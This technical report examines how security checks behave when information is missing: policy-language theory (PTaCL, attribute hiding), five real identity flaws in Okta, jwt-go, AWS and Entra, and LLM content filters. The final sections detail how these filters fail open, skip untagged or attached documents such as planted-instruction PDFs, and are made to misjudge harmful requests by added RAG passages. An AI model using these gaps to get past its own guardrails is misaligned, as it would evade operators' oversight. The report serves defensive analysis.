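When a request under the first policy has no nationality, PTaCL cannot determine whether the prohibition on Austrians applies. If it does, the decision is "deny". If it doesn't, the prohibition returns "not applicable", which the policy's default turns into "allow". PTaCL therefore returns both decisions. Crampton and Morisset recommend a conservative rule that allows a request only if "allow" is the only decision returned. Under this rule, the reviewer with no recorded nationality cannot open the document.

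XACML has the same "Indeterminate" result as the newer OASIS draft and likewise leaves the implementer to decide how to handle it. Griesmayer and Morisset write that a cautious enforcement point treats it as a denial, while a risk-prone one allows the request if "allow" is among the possible decisions. The application also has to notice the result. In the product that Axiomatics' *Authorization decisions* documents, "Indeterminate" arrives with the web status code 200 ("OK"), just as "Permit" and "Deny" do. If the software cannot connect to a source of attributes, the application may instead receive a technical error with status code 500, so it has to handle missing information in both forms.

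The last row of the table shows a problem that three-valued logic does not solve. The first policy denies access to a reviewer with both nationalities, but permits it if the Austrian one is missing from the request. The nationality attribute still has a value, "French", so nothing looks unknown. Crampton and Morisset call it an attribute-hiding attack when a user withholds facts to get a better decision, and they believe they were the first to identify the problem. This can also happen by accident, for example when a certificate expires or an attribute gets lost in transmission.

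### What PTaCL guarantees

Crampton and Morisset offer two ways to prevent attribute hiding. They prove the theorems behind both and check the proofs in Isabelle, a proof assistant.

One approach restricts the sources of facts. If removing facts from a request either leaves each target's result unchanged or makes it unknown, then removing facts can only add to the set of possible decisions. So if the incomplete request yields only "allow", the complete one must as well. This requires, for example, that a source return either all of a user's nationalities or none. Crampton and Morisset concede that this may not hold where an organisation has little control over the servers that supply its attributes. The policy author must also avoid PTaCL's "optional" operator, which turns an unknown into a false.

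The other approach restricts the policies and makes no assumption about the sources. Targets may not contain negations, and policies may combine decisions only with deny-by-default and a strong "and". The strong "and" does not ignore a "not applicable" result, because an attacker may have caused it by hiding a fact. If one rule returns "allow" and another returns "not applicable", the strong "and" returns "not applicable", which deny-by-default turns into a denial. XACML's usual operators would ignore the second rule and return "allow".

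This restriction is severe. If an author joins "deny Austrians" to "allow everyone" with the strong "and", the policy also refuses French reviewers, because the prohibition does not apply to them. The author has to list who may review the document instead, as the second policy in the table does.

Even the second policy is not quite what the organisation wants, because it admits a French-Austrian reviewer. No safe policy could admit a French reviewer and refuse a French-Austrian one, because the facts in the first request are a subset of those in the second. To separate the two safely, the organisation would need a reliable source that supplies the explicit fact that a reviewer is not Austrian. A safe policy is also not necessarily sensible, since one that allows everyone to do everything is safe in this sense.

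### Automatic certification

Griesmayer and Morisset apply the safety condition to single policies and call it resistance. Their tool, ATRAP, searches for a counterexample to resistance and, if it finds none, tries to construct a proof.

Checking every possible request is infeasible even for nationality alone, because the United Nations has 193 members and a person may hold any number of nationalities, which gives 2^193 possible requests. But a policy that mentions only Austria treats all other countries alike, so ATRAP replaces them with a single "new value". That leaves four requests: no nationality, Austrian, another nationality, or both. The tool also needs to test removing only one fact at a time, because if removing several facts turns a refusal into a permit, one of the individual removals along the way must have caused the change.

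For the policy that denies Austrians, ATRAP prints two requests. The request with only the new value gets "allow", and the one that also lists Austria gets "deny". A policy author can see from them which fact someone would have to hide.

ATRAP uses the structure of the policy that allows the French to find a proof that it is resistant. The target is a simple positive match, the policy contains no negation, and deny-by-default preserves resistance. Isabelle then checks the proof, so users don't have to trust ATRAP's search. Other rules let ATRAP prove parts of a policy separately. For example, joining two resistant policies with the strong "and" gives another resistant policy.

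In a test on 300 randomly generated policies, 252 were resistant and the other 48 had counterexamples. Griesmayer and Morisset warn that random policies may not resemble real ones, so this result is weak evidence of how common the fault is in practice. The time for a complete search grew exponentially with the number of attribute values in the policy. Building proofs was usually faster but became less reliable as policies grew. ATRAP found proofs for all 957 resistant policies in the simplest group but only 503 of 861 in a more complex one, so a policy may still be resistant if the tool fails to find a proof.

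Researchers have built similar checks for other languages. *A Rigorous Framework for Specification, Analysis and Enforcement of Access Control Policies* (2016) describes one for FACPL. The check tests whether attributes added to a request at run time could lead to unexpected authorisations.

### When part of a policy fails

Sometimes part of the policy itself is missing. A company might combine rules from its sales, legal and security departments, and the security rules might fail to load. In 2010, Crampton and Huth proposed a way to handle such failures. As Crampton and Morisset describe it, the policy evaluation returns a set of decisions and makes a best effort to reach a conclusive answer.

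For example, suppose that any denial overrides the permits. If the legal department's rules deny the upload, the security rules cannot change the outcome, so the failure does no harm. If the legal and sales rules both allow the upload, the result depends on the missing security decision and could be either "allow" or "deny".

Crampton and Huth's approach assumes that failures are benign, such as faults in hardware, software or network connections. PTaCL uses similar sets but resolves them differently, because a user may have provoked the failure. For example, clients forced Envoy to send invalid requests to its authorization service. A best effort to reach an answer is reasonable after a random fault, but an attacker who can trigger the fault may be able to choose the answer.

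Ten failed parts with three possible decisions each give 59,049 combinations, but Crampton and Morisset show that the common operators don't require checking them all. For policies in which denials override permits, they rank the decisions from "deny" through "allow" to "not applicable". The lowest possible result is the lowest decision in any of the sets. To find the highest possible result, the program takes the highest decision from each set and then the lowest of those. If the two results agree, the missing information doesn't affect the decision. Otherwise, the conservative rule denies the request. Crampton and Morisset found no such shortcut for policies in which the first applicable rule decides.

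### Filling in the missing facts

When attributes are missing, PTaCL and XACML may return decisions that don't match the outcomes that are really possible. *On missing attributes in access control* (Crampton, Morisset and Zannone, 2015) addressed this weakness. For example, a policy might allow Belgians and deny the Dutch, with denials taking priority. A request that lists only Belgian nationality gets a plain "allow", although the user might also be Dutch.

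Extended evaluation adds each possible combination of missing facts to the request, evaluates each resulting request and collects the decisions. For the Belgian user, the result contains both "allow" and "deny", so the enforcement point can detect that a missing fact could change the answer.

Constraints and precomputed results make this practical. The operator can state constraints that exclude impossible requests, such as a limit of three nationalities per person. If a request already lists Belgian, British and French nationality, the user cannot also be Dutch, and "allow" is the only possible outcome. The system can also do most of the computation in advance and store the results in binary decision diagrams, which are compact networks of yes-or-no tests. Each decision has its own diagram, and the check follows a single path through it to determine whether that decision is possible.

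Building the diagrams took about 1.5 seconds for the policy of CONTINUE, a conference-management system. That policy has 298 rules and 47 attribute values. The slowest published test took just under four seconds. It used an online shop's policy, which has only 12 rules but several numerical attributes, such as the number of items in an order. These delays are minor because a system has to rebuild the diagrams only when the policy or the constraints change. In the worst case, though, a diagram's size grows exponentially with the number of attribute values.

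The results depend heavily on the constraints. Without them, every request under the CONTINUE policy could in principle end in "allow" once enough facts were added, compared with 59% of requests when the constraints were applied. A missing constraint can therefore make the check far too pessimistic or optimistic, depending on how the enforcement point treats a mixed result.

Combined with the conservative rule, extended evaluation would refuse nearly every Belgian, because almost any of them might also be Dutch. As with the Austrian document, a trusted source can resolve this by stating that the user is not Dutch, since extended evaluation accepts negative facts. The method can thus show an operator which facts are worth collecting, but someone still has to collect them.

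### What the proofs assume

These proofs take the list of relevant facts as given. ATRAP considers only the attributes that a policy mentions. If the upload policy has no scan requirement, ATRAP can certify it as resistant and the report will still go out unscanned.

A whole policy can be missing in the same way. In an example from *Beyond Policy Engines* (2026), one policy source permits an action and another denies it, but the software that selects the sources passes only the first to the evaluator. The evaluator then correctly permits the action based on what it received. Detecting the omission requires a trustworthy list of the policies that should have been included.

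The policy may also be unfinished when somebody wants to verify it. Gheorghiu (2026), in *Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies*, notes that existing methods assume a complete policy, and proposes a way to verify properties that hold however pending decisions turn out. If Alice, Bob or Carol will chair a conference, an administrator can verify before the appointment that none of them could review a particular paper as chair. If Dave later becomes a candidate, only his case needs a new check. However, the method assumes that later changes only add rules, so the guarantee no longer follows if someone removes one.

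The proofs also assume that the facts in a request are true, so they don't cover stale ones. Even a policy proved safe against missing information will accept the approval of yesterday's draft for today's file. The proofs can help with stale facts only if the system first discards anything too old to trust, so that those facts count as missing. The system needs to discard malformed records too. *On Attribute Retrieval in ABAC* (Morisset, Ravidas and Zannone, 2020) points out that many systems retrieve attributes from outside sources such as sensors, and that incorrect values can lead to incorrect decisions.

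*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) separates the two risks in a formula:

```
P(unsafe action allowed) ≤ P(context is wrong)
                           + P(unsafe action allowed, given correct context)
```

A proof about the policy can reduce only the second term. The first term includes errors in the context, such as misclassified documents, stale information about services and missing risk labels on actions. If the context were wrong for 2% of an agent's tool calls and the second term were zero, the formula would guarantee only that the guardrail allows unsafe actions in at most 2% of calls.

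For agents, much of the context may come from text that nobody has verified. *LEANGUARD* does not accept text in tool outputs as evidence, so a document saying "the manager approved this" cannot count as an approval. *FAVA* (2026) uses a solver to check an agent's planned actions against rules about where data may go, such as a ban on sending secrets over the network. Its guarantee covers the graph of data sources, tools and destinations that the solver receives, but not the completeness of the earlier step that extracts information from natural language. If that step misses another customer's data in a report, the solver can correctly find that no rule forbids uploading it.

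## What happened when identity checks lacked the information they relied on?

An identity check can fail because the information it relies on never arrives, arrives in a form the software does not expect, or arrives but the software does not read it. Five flaws that became public between 2020 and 2025 include examples of each.

Most of these cases involve tokens. A token is a digital document that one system issues and another accepts as proof of identity, usually because it carries the issuer's signature. Its entries, called claims, identify things like the issuer, the user and the service that should accept the token.

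### Okta: no answer from the directory

Okta provides login services to companies. In its "delegated authentication", an employee types a password into Okta's login page, and the company's own staff directory checks it. If the connection to the directory is down or overloaded, Okta can fall back on a cached record of the employee's last successful login. This is a fairly cautious form of failing stale, because the employee still has to enter the password that worked last time.

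To compare the two logins, Okta joined the user's ID, username and password into one string and computed a hash, a short fingerprint that should change whenever the string changes. According to Okta's advisory (2024), the algorithm was bcrypt, and under certain conditions a user could log in based on the cached record. One condition was a username of at least 52 characters. Okta did not explain the number, but Scott, in *Okta bcrypt and 52 character usernames*, worked out the likely reason. Bcrypt uses only the first 72 bytes of its input, so if the ID takes up 20 characters and the username 52, no room remains for the password and it does not affect the hash.

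The flaw therefore combined two of the three causes: the directory's answer never arrived, and the fallback did not read the password. It also depended on the user having logged in before and the company not requiring a second login factor.

Okta introduced the bug in a routine release on 23 July 2024. It discovered the bug 99 days later, on 30 October, and fixed it the same day by switching to a different algorithm. In its advisory, Okta mentioned no known misuse but recommended that customers search their logs for unexpected logins from that period. The advisory's conditions for the bug include usernames of exactly 52 characters, but its recommendation covers only longer ones. According to Scott's arithmetic, the 52-character usernames were exposed too, so customers who followed the recommendation literally could have missed them.

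### jwt-go: a list where the code expected text

Programs written in Go used a library called jwt-go to read tokens. The library could check a token's "audience" claim, which names the service the token is for. Without this check, a service might accept a genuine token that the user had obtained for another service.

The token standard allows the audience to be a list, since one token may be meant for several services. But jwt-go expected a single piece of text. According to NVD's *CVE-2020-26160*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the library failed to convert the list and used an empty value instead. In outline, the check then worked like this:

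```
audience = the claim, if it is text; otherwise empty
if audience is empty:
    return "valid", unless the claim is required
return whether audience matches this service
```

The second line sensibly lets a developer accept tokens that have no audience by making the audience claim optional. The mistake was to give an unreadable audience the same empty value as a missing one. As a result, a token whose audience list named only other services passed if the developer had made the claim optional and the service had no audience check of its own.

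The Go Vulnerability Database's *GO-2020-0017* (2021) traces the flaw to a version from July 2015 and credits GitHub user christopher-wong with reporting it. Snyk's *Access Restriction Bypass Affecting github.com/dgrijalva/jwt-go package* (2020) dates the disclosure to 30 July 2020, five years later. A preview of the library's fourth version fixed the flaw, but the older versions were never patched. GitHub's advisory, reproduced in CIRCL's *ghsa-w73w-5m7g-f7qc* (2021), recommends moving to a successor library, golang-jwt, which each development team had to do itself. None of these entries reports an attack, but the library runs inside other companies' software, so nobody can collect such reports systematically.

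### AWS Amplify: a condition that disappeared

Amplify is an AWS framework for building web and mobile apps. For each project, it creates IAM roles, which are sets of permissions that someone can take on temporarily, for example to read stored files. A role's trust policy determines who may take it on. An app's users sign in through another AWS service, Cognito, which keeps a separate "identity pool" for each app. Cognito's tokens include the pool's ID, so a trust policy can limit a role to one app's users.

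As Datadog's *Amplified exposure* (2024) describes, Amplify rewrote the trust policy as a project changed:

| Stage of the project | Trust policy | Who could take on the role |
|---|---|---|
| New, with no sign-in feature | Deny | Nobody |
| Developer adds sign-in | Allow, if the token comes from this app's pool | The app's users |
| Developer removes sign-in | Allow | Anyone in the world |

When a developer removed the sign-in feature, Amplify deleted the pool and the condition that named it, but left the permission to assume the role in place. Restoring the original "Deny" would have been safe. The role also kept its existing permissions, and Datadog found that some of its own customers had exposed roles with full access to AWS's file storage service. The customers Datadog spoke to had most often removed the feature because they had switched to a different login system. Amplify did not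 warn them that removing it would expose the role.

The fault affected projects from August 2019 to January 2024. An earlier version of the fault was worse in one respect, because it occurred without anyone removing anything. From July 2018 to August 2019, the command-line version of Amplify gave every new project a trust policy that checked whether the user had signed in, but not which pool they had signed in to. A code change in August 2019 ended this by accident.

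Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, found the problem while studying misconfigured trust policies. Its researchers collected over 8,000 role identifiers from public code and tested whether they could take on the roles. More than 90% of the exposed roles had similar names, which led the researchers to Amplify. Three exposed roles were in AWS's own sample code.

AWS released a fix on 9 January 2024, the day of Datadog's report, but it only prevented new cases. To protect existing roles, AWS also changed the service that issues temporary credentials. According to AWS's *CVE-2024-28056* (2024), this service now stops other AWS accounts from taking on any role that trusts Cognito without naming a pool. Attempts to create such a role without restricting conditions also fail. By April 2024 the new protection covered both versions of the fault. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-28056* (2024)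 notes that attackers may have used the exposed roles to gain unauthorised access, but neither AWS nor Datadog reported a confirmed case.

### GitHub's tokens: the unread repository

Companies often use GitHub to run automated jobs that deploy software to AWS. These jobs once needed a stored password or key. Since 2021, GitHub has been able to give each job a short-lived signed token instead, which AWS exchanges for temporary credentials. One claim in the token identifies the job's repository. An AWS trust policy that accepts GitHub's tokens without checking this claim will accept a job from any repository on GitHub.

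For Datadog's *No keys attached* (2023), researchers gathered more than 500 role identifiers from over 275 AWS accounts and found that they could take on "a number of" the roles. The official instructions from GitHub and AWS were correct, and Datadog blamed insecure examples in unofficial guides and a poor understanding of how the tokens work. A security team at Tinder independently found the same omission, which Tinder's *Identifying vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions & AWS OIDC Configurations* calls a common occurrence.

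One of the exposed roles belonged to the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS). Its engineers had written the right condition, but they put its repository and audience tests in two blocks with the same name. Terraform, the tool that turned their code into an AWS policy, keeps only the last block when a name is repeated, so it dropped the repository test. Anyone reviewing the source code would still have seen that test, even though it was missing from the policy in AWS.

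The role could read and change backup copies of GDS's private code. Datadog reported the flaw on 9 May 2023, and GDS fixed it within 26 hours and reduced the role's permissions. According to GDS, an attacker could not have changed the government's websites immediately, but might have changed them later if the team had restored from a tampered backup. GDS checked its audit logs and found no exploitation.

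Two years later, in June 2025, AWS began refusing to create a role that trusts GitHub's tokens unless the role's trust policy tests the claim that identifies the repository. AWS's *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers* lists similar requirements for other services that many organisations share, such as GitLab and Terraform Cloud. But AWS does not apply the requirement to an existing trust policy until someone edits it, so an old role can still accept tokens from strangers' repositories. AWS (2026) announced in February that trust policies could test additional claims from GitHub, Google and two other providers. This lets authors write stricter conditions, but it does not protect a role whose author forgets to include one.

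For Amplify, AWS had also blocked the use of old roles. It probably could not do the same here. AWS runs Cognito and can tell whether a pool and a role belong to the same account, but it cannot know which GitHub repositories a customer considers its own.

A serious breach in 2025 involved the same link between GitHub and AWS but had a different cause. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes how attackers stole a developer's GitHub credentials with malware and got into the company's repositories. They then assumed an AWS role through the legitimate trust relationship. They became administrators in less than 72 hours, copied files and destroyed production systems. Google Cloud criticises the role's excessive permissions but does not report that its trust policy failed to name a repository. The case therefore shows how much damage an intruder can do with such a role, but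 it is not evidence that missing information caused harm.

### Microsoft Entra: the unverified tenant

Entra ID manages logins for organisations that use Microsoft's cloud. Each organisation has a tenant, its own directory of users and settings. Microsoft's services used internal "Actor tokens" to act on a user's behalf when communicating with one another. Each token recorded the tenant it came from, but the Azure AD Graph API, an old interface for managing directories, did not properly verify it.

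Mollema (2025) reports in *One Token to rule them all* that an Actor token from his test tenant let him act as any user in another tenant, including its most powerful administrators. Someone acting as one of those administrators could take over the organisation's email, files and cloud systems. Actor tokens also bypassed Conditional Access, the rules organisations normally use to restrict when and how users may log in, so customers had no setting that would have protected them.

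Mollema, a Dutch security researcher, was preparing conference talks when he tried a token on a second tenant, expecting a refusal. He told The Stack (2025) that he repeated the test to make sure he wasn't imagining the result. He used only tenants he had legitimate access to. He reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft had corrected the validation code worldwide by 17 July. In August, Microsoft also stopped applications from using their own credentials to obtain these tokens for the old interface.

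Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in CIRCL's *MSRC_CVE-2025-55241* (2025), first gave the flaw a severity score of 9.0 and later corrected it to 10.0, the maximum. It lists the flaw as not exploited. Neither the advisory nor Mollema's report gives the date the faulty check went into service.

### Which of these checks failed open?

Only jwt-go had a true fail-open default. When its check could not interpret the audience claim, it returned "valid". The same token would have failed if the developer had made the claim required.

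Okta deliberately chose to fail stale by falling back to a cached login. Ignoring the password was an oversight, and it made an otherwise cautious fallback admit people without the right password. A company that blocked all logins during a directory outage would have avoided the problem, but its employees would have been locked out whenever the connection failed.

The Amplify, GitHub and Entra flaws were also omissions, because the tokens contained the pool, the repository and the tenant but the checks on them were missing. No error occurred, so a setting that blocks requests after an error would not have helped. A different IAM condition operator would not have helped either, since no condition in the faulty AWS trust policies tested the pool or the repository. Those policies would have counted as safe under Tschantz and Krishnamurthi's definition, as would an upload policy with no scan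 requirement.

The AWS faults can arguably be called fail-open defaults, although a rule was missing rather than a value. IAM applied no restriction when a condition was absent, so when GDS's condition was lost on its way to AWS, the policy allowed access that the condition would have blocked. AWS later began rejecting trust policies that lack the necessary condition, which amounts to failing closed when part of the policy is missing. The argument doesn't extend to Entra, where the error was in Microsoft's own validation code and no customer could have supplied the missing test.

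### What the logs showed

In all five failures, a successful attack would have produced a normal login, grant of credentials or response. The logs differed mainly in how easily someone could use them to identify the attack afterwards.

| Flaw | How long it stood | Trace that misuse would leave | Misuse found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okta | 99 days | A successful login with a long username | None reported |
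| jwt-go | Five years until disclosure | Presumably an ordinary accepted request | None reported |
| AWS Amplify | July 2018 to early 2024, in two versions | A grant of credentials with another account's pool ID | None confirmed |
| GitHub's tokens | From 2021 at the earliest; some old roles may still be open | A grant of credentials with an outside repository's name | None at GDS |
| Microsoft Entra | Unknown start, fixed in July 2025 | None for reading the directory; an odd audit entry for most changes | None, according to Microsoft |

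In both AWS cases, the trust policy failed to check the pool or repository behind a request, but AWS's audit service, CloudTrail, recorded it each time someone took on a role this way. Datadog could therefore publish searches that list every use of a role by an outsider. The information needed to refuse the request was available, and a customer could have found the problem by comparing the CloudTrail log with a list of its own repositories, even without knowing about the flaw.

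Okta's customers had less information, because a login that exploited the flaw looked in their logs like any other login by the same employee. Administrators could narrow the search by username length, but they then had to judge whether each remaining login was "unexpected".

Entra's logs were the poorest. Microsoft kept no log of issuing the internal tokens, and the old interface did not log requests to read data. An intruder could have copied staff details, security settings and stored device-recovery keys without leaving a trace in the victim's tenant. The audit log usually recorded changes, but under a real administrator's name. Mollema noticed that these entries combined the administrator's username with the display name of a Microsoft product such as Exchange. He published a search for this combination, but before his report, nobody outside Microsoft would have had much reason to look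 for it.

"No evidence of misuse" is therefore a stronger statement in some of these cases than in others. GDS could check its audit logs for use of a particular role. Microsoft's vice president for security response engineering told The Stack that the company had found no evidence of abuse, and Mollema says this finding came from Microsoft's internal telemetry. Microsoft may well have records that its customers lack, but the customers cannot check them.

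### Why these cases give no failure rate

Incidents are published only if somebody notices them, and in the five cases above that depended a good deal on luck. Mollema was polishing a presentation when the fault came to light. Datadog was looking for other people's configuration mistakes when it found one introduced by AWS's own software. The clearest example is the earlier version of the Amplify fault, which appeared in 2018 and disappeared from new projects in 2019 through an unrelated change. It became public only in 2024, because Datadog noticed that some old roles did not fit the pattern it already knew. If their owners had deleted those roles, the fault would probably have remained unknown.

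Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that people notice when a system wrongly refuses access sooner than when it wrongly grants it. Public reports will therefore tend to cover outages, such as Google Cloud's in 2025, more fully than failures that let people in.

Disclosure rules have also kept some flaws out of the record. Software makers and researchers register vulnerabilities in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). According to Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022), a rule added in 2019 allowed entries for cloud services if customers or other companies had to do something to resolve the problem. Cloud providers usually repair their own systems, so many flaws did not qualify. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) acknowledges that providers used to say nothing about vulnerabilities they had found and fixed unless customers needed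 to act. It also announces that Microsoft will begin publishing entries for cloud services too. The Entra flaw has such an entry, although customers had nothing to install. If Microsoft's own staff had found and fixed it five years earlier, there might be no public account of it.

A failure rate would also require a count of the checks that worked. Datadog's searches come closest to providing a rate, because the researchers tested a known number of roles, but their reports do not give the number exposed. Even with that number, the rate might not apply to other roles, because the sample included only those whose identifiers had appeared in public code, and the companies that publish them may be more or less careful than average.

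For the same reason, these five cases don't show how common each cause is. In three of them, the system received the information but didn't read it, a kind of fault that researchers can find from outside by presenting a token the system should refuse. A fallback that goes wrong only when a directory is unreachable is much harder for an outsider to test, and Okta's own staff found the one in its system.

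## What do content filters do when they cannot read or score a message?

A content filter is a guardrail that classifies text, and it usually runs twice for each exchange with a model. As Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes, the filter inspects the user's prompt before the application sends it to the model, then inspects the model's response. Most filters are AI models. They score text for categories such as violence, self-harm or attempts to manipulate the model, and the service blocks anything that scores above a chosen threshold.

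Suppose the sales employee asks the agent to read a PDF from the customer before it writes the report. Somebody may have planted instructions in the PDF, so the company runs a filter on everything the model receives and produces. The filter can lack what it needs in several ways:

| What is missing | Example | What the filter can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Time or a connection | The filter is overloaded | Nothing |
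| A readable format | The filter handles only plain text | Perhaps score the employee's question, but not the PDF |
| A label | The application does not mark which text came from the customer | Run general checks, but perhaps not the one for planted instructions |
| The conversation so far | The filter receives only the latest message | Score that message by itself |

A timeout or a missing conversation can affect the filtering of either the prompt or the response. When the conversation is missing, the filter still returns a score, but that score may be wrong.

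The vendors' documentation is mostly undated and can change, so the main descriptions below give the month in which the documentation read that way.

### When the filter is down or too slow

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted service for OpenAI's models, fails open. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* (as of April 2026), if the filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request "still completes without content filtering". Microsoft's example response has the status code 200 and the finish reason "length", which an answer that passed the filter can also have. The unfiltered response differs by including an error object in its `content_filter_results` field, with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for this object, but the overview mentions no setting that would block the request instead.

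Google's filter, Model Armor, also fails open when it runs as part of Google's platform for Gemini models. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (as of October 2026), the platform skips the filter and continues if Model Armor isn't available in the region, is temporarily unreachable, or has an internal error. Google warns that this can occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses.

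By contrast, a configuration mistake can cause an error. If the platform sends a request to a region that lacks the customer's filter template, the request fails. In blocking mode, Model Armor also still reports permission and quota problems. But when an administrator turns on Model Armor for a whole project, the default mode only inspects prompts rather than blocking them, so prompts that violate the policy go through even when the filter is working.

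LiteLLM, a gateway that connects applications to models from many providers, can call outside filters through adapters, and what it does by default when a filter fails depends on the adapter. LiteLLM's *Generic Guardrail API* (as of December 2026) describes an adapter that by default blocks the request after any error. Operators can change this with two settings. One lets requests through only when the filter is unreachable, and the other lets them through after any error, including a malformed answer. LiteLLM calls the broader setting "a complete bypass on failure" and logs each bypass at its critical level. Operators can also have the gateway retry a check that timed out, so that it doesn't have to block the request or let it through unchecked because of a brief fault. With a five-second limit and one retry, a user might wait ten seconds.

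LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* (also December 2026), an adapter for Gray Swan's Cygnal filter, does the opposite and lets requests proceed by default if Cygnal fails. Cygnal returns a score from 0 to 1, and LiteLLM counts the check as failed if the score is missing, is text instead of a number, or falls outside that range. A simpler test, such as "block if the score is at least 0.5", could treat some of these replies as safe. LiteLLM instead records the status `guardrail_failed_to_respond`, so although the message still goes through, an operator can find out that the check failed.

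Other adapters fail closed. LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS* lists "block" as the default when that filter is unavailable, and LiteLLM documents the same default for the XecGuard filter. Switching filters can therefore change what happens in an outage, even if the operator doesn't change any outage settings.

A filter can also fail open behind a gateway that fails closed. Fiddler, which sells a filter that connects to LiteLLM, documents two settings. By default, LiteLLM blocks the request if it cannot reach Fiddler. But if it reaches Fiddler and one of Fiddler's internal checks times out, the default is "open". This resembles the swallowed scanner error in the report upload, except that the operator can change Fiddler's default.

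The name of the `fail_open` setting in LangChain's code for connecting to Model Armor can mislead. The setting lets a prompt continue after Model Armor has flagged it as unsafe, so an operator who turned it on to keep working during outages would also turn off blocking.

### Files and missing labels

Model Armor's integration with the Gemini platform does not support prompts or responses that contain documents, so the customer's PDF would reach the model unscreened. Google advises calling Model Armor directly to screen documents. LiteLLM's adapter for Model Armor can send it documents and, according to LiteLLM, blocks any document it cannot submit for scanning. The same adapter lets images through unscanned, so this filter would not check a photograph of the page.

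Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for hosted models, has a prompt-attack filter that looks for text meant to override the developer's instructions. The developer's own instructions can look much the same. A bank might tell the model that it is a banking assistant, and an attacker might tell it that it is something else. Developers therefore put tags around the user's text so that the filter can tell the two apart. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (as of June 2026) states that without these tags, Bedrock does not filter prompt attacks in requests made through its InvokeModel operations.

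The other Bedrock filters, by contrast, check the whole prompt if it has no tags, but only the tagged parts if it has some, according to AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* (as of July 2026).

| Where the tags are | Text that the other filters check | Text that the prompt-attack filter checks |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Everything | Nothing |
| Around the employee's question | The question | The question |
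| Around the question and the customer's document | Both | Both |

A developer who notices that the prompt-attack filter is inactive might add tags around the employee's question. The tags turn on that filter for the question but stop the other filters from checking the customer's document. AWS presents this narrower check as useful because it saves time and money when search results come from trusted sources. A customer's document isn't a trusted source, so the developer would need to tag it as well.

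Bedrock can report how much text it checked. AWS's *GuardrailTextCharactersCoverage* describes two counts, the characters the guardrail covered and the total characters. A gap between them would reveal an untagged document. The counts may not show that the prompt-attack filter alone did nothing, because they are for the whole guardrail.

Microsoft stated in November 2025 that Azure similarly requires markers around a document's text to detect attacks hidden in it. A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* also says that developers should convert special characters in the document to a standard form so that the safety system can parse it. A document could therefore have the markers but still be malformed because its special characters were not converted.

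### "Scored safe" and "not scored"

An application that checks only for a block works like this:

```
if the service blocked the prompt or answer:
    refuse
show the answer
```

If Azure's filter is down, it blocks nothing, so the application shows the unfiltered answer. In an agent, the answer might be a tool call that the program then carries out. Microsoft's .NET sample code catches the error that a blocked prompt raises but does not read the filter results.

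To tell the two cases apart, the application needs positive evidence that the filter ran:

| Service | Evidence of a pass | Evidence that no score exists |
|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI | A severity level for each category, with "filtered" set to false | An error object in the filter results |
| Model Armor, called directly | `NO_MATCH_FOUND` together with the invocation result `SUCCESS` | The invocation result `PARTIAL` or `FAILURE` |
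| Model Armor inside the Gemini platform | Not in the response; the operator needs the logs | Not in the response; the operator needs the logs |

Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* explains that Azure returns severity levels only when annotations are on. When annotations are off, a response that passed may contain no filter results. Developers who want to treat missing results as "not scored" therefore need to turn annotations on first, or they will reject clean answers.

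The application should also treat an empty result as missing. In *GPT-4 content_filter_error*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, users report Azure's "not filtered" error on responses with tool calls, and one found that the request worked without the tool call. A response posted there has an empty set of filter results for the prompt, with no score or error. Code that looks for a category marked "filtered" would find none and continue.

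The 2024 and November 2025 versions of Microsoft's documentation put the error object in `content_filter_result`, while the April 2026 version puts it in `content_filter_results`. Code that checks only one of these names will miss an error under the other.

Model Armor's direct responses have separate fields for whether any filter matched and whether the filters ran. Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult* defines `NO_MATCH_FOUND` to mean that no filter met its matching criteria. Read literally, this is also true if every filter was skipped. The invocation result is `SUCCESS` if all filters ran, `PARTIAL` if some did not and `FAILURE` if none did. An application that reads only the match state could mistake a complete failure for a pass.

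The application gets less information inside the Gemini platform. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, documentation for a tool that tests AI applications, warns that a successful response without a block signal does not prove that screening ran. It recommends turning on Google's logging and counting skipped checks separately from clean results. An operator can then find the skipped checks, but the application cannot use the response to stop an unscreened tool call.

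### When harmless text changes the verdict

A filter can also run normally and misjudge a message because of the text around it. This matters for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an application searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the user's question. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, tested whether harmless passages change a filter's verdict. An earlier version of the study had the title *RAG Makes Guardrails Unsafe?*

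They took 6,795 harmful questions from seven test sets and added five passages from Wikipedia to each. Five models served as filters: three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's GPT-oss models. Each judged every question with and without the passages. The passages did not make the questions any less harmful, so a reliable filter should have given the same verdict both times. The researchers called a change of verdict a flip:

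```
flip rate = messages whose verdict changed / all messages
```

For the output test, eight models answered the questions with the passages available, producing 54,179 answers. The filters then judged each answer twice, once with the question and passages and once with the question alone. The researchers also ran 1,569 safe questions through the input test.

| Test | Average flip rate | Flips from right to wrong |
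|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions | 10.9% | 72% |
| Answers to harmful questions | 8.4% | 64% of 150 flips checked by hand |
| Safe questions | About 14% | 33% |

Flip rates on harmful questions ranged from 3% to 24% across the filters. Llama Guard 4 had the highest rate, and about 90% of its flips went from right to wrong. Out of every 1,000 harmful questions, it would have missed roughly 216 with the passages that it caught without them. But it had the fewest flips on safe questions.

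The passages tended to push verdicts towards "safe" on both harmful and safe questions, which reduced false alarms but caused the filters to miss harmful requests. The researchers suggest two explanations. The filters may associate encyclopaedic text with harmless content, or the extra complexity may make them uncertain, in which case they default to "safe". The second would be a kind of failing open inside the model, but the researchers did not test which explanation is right.

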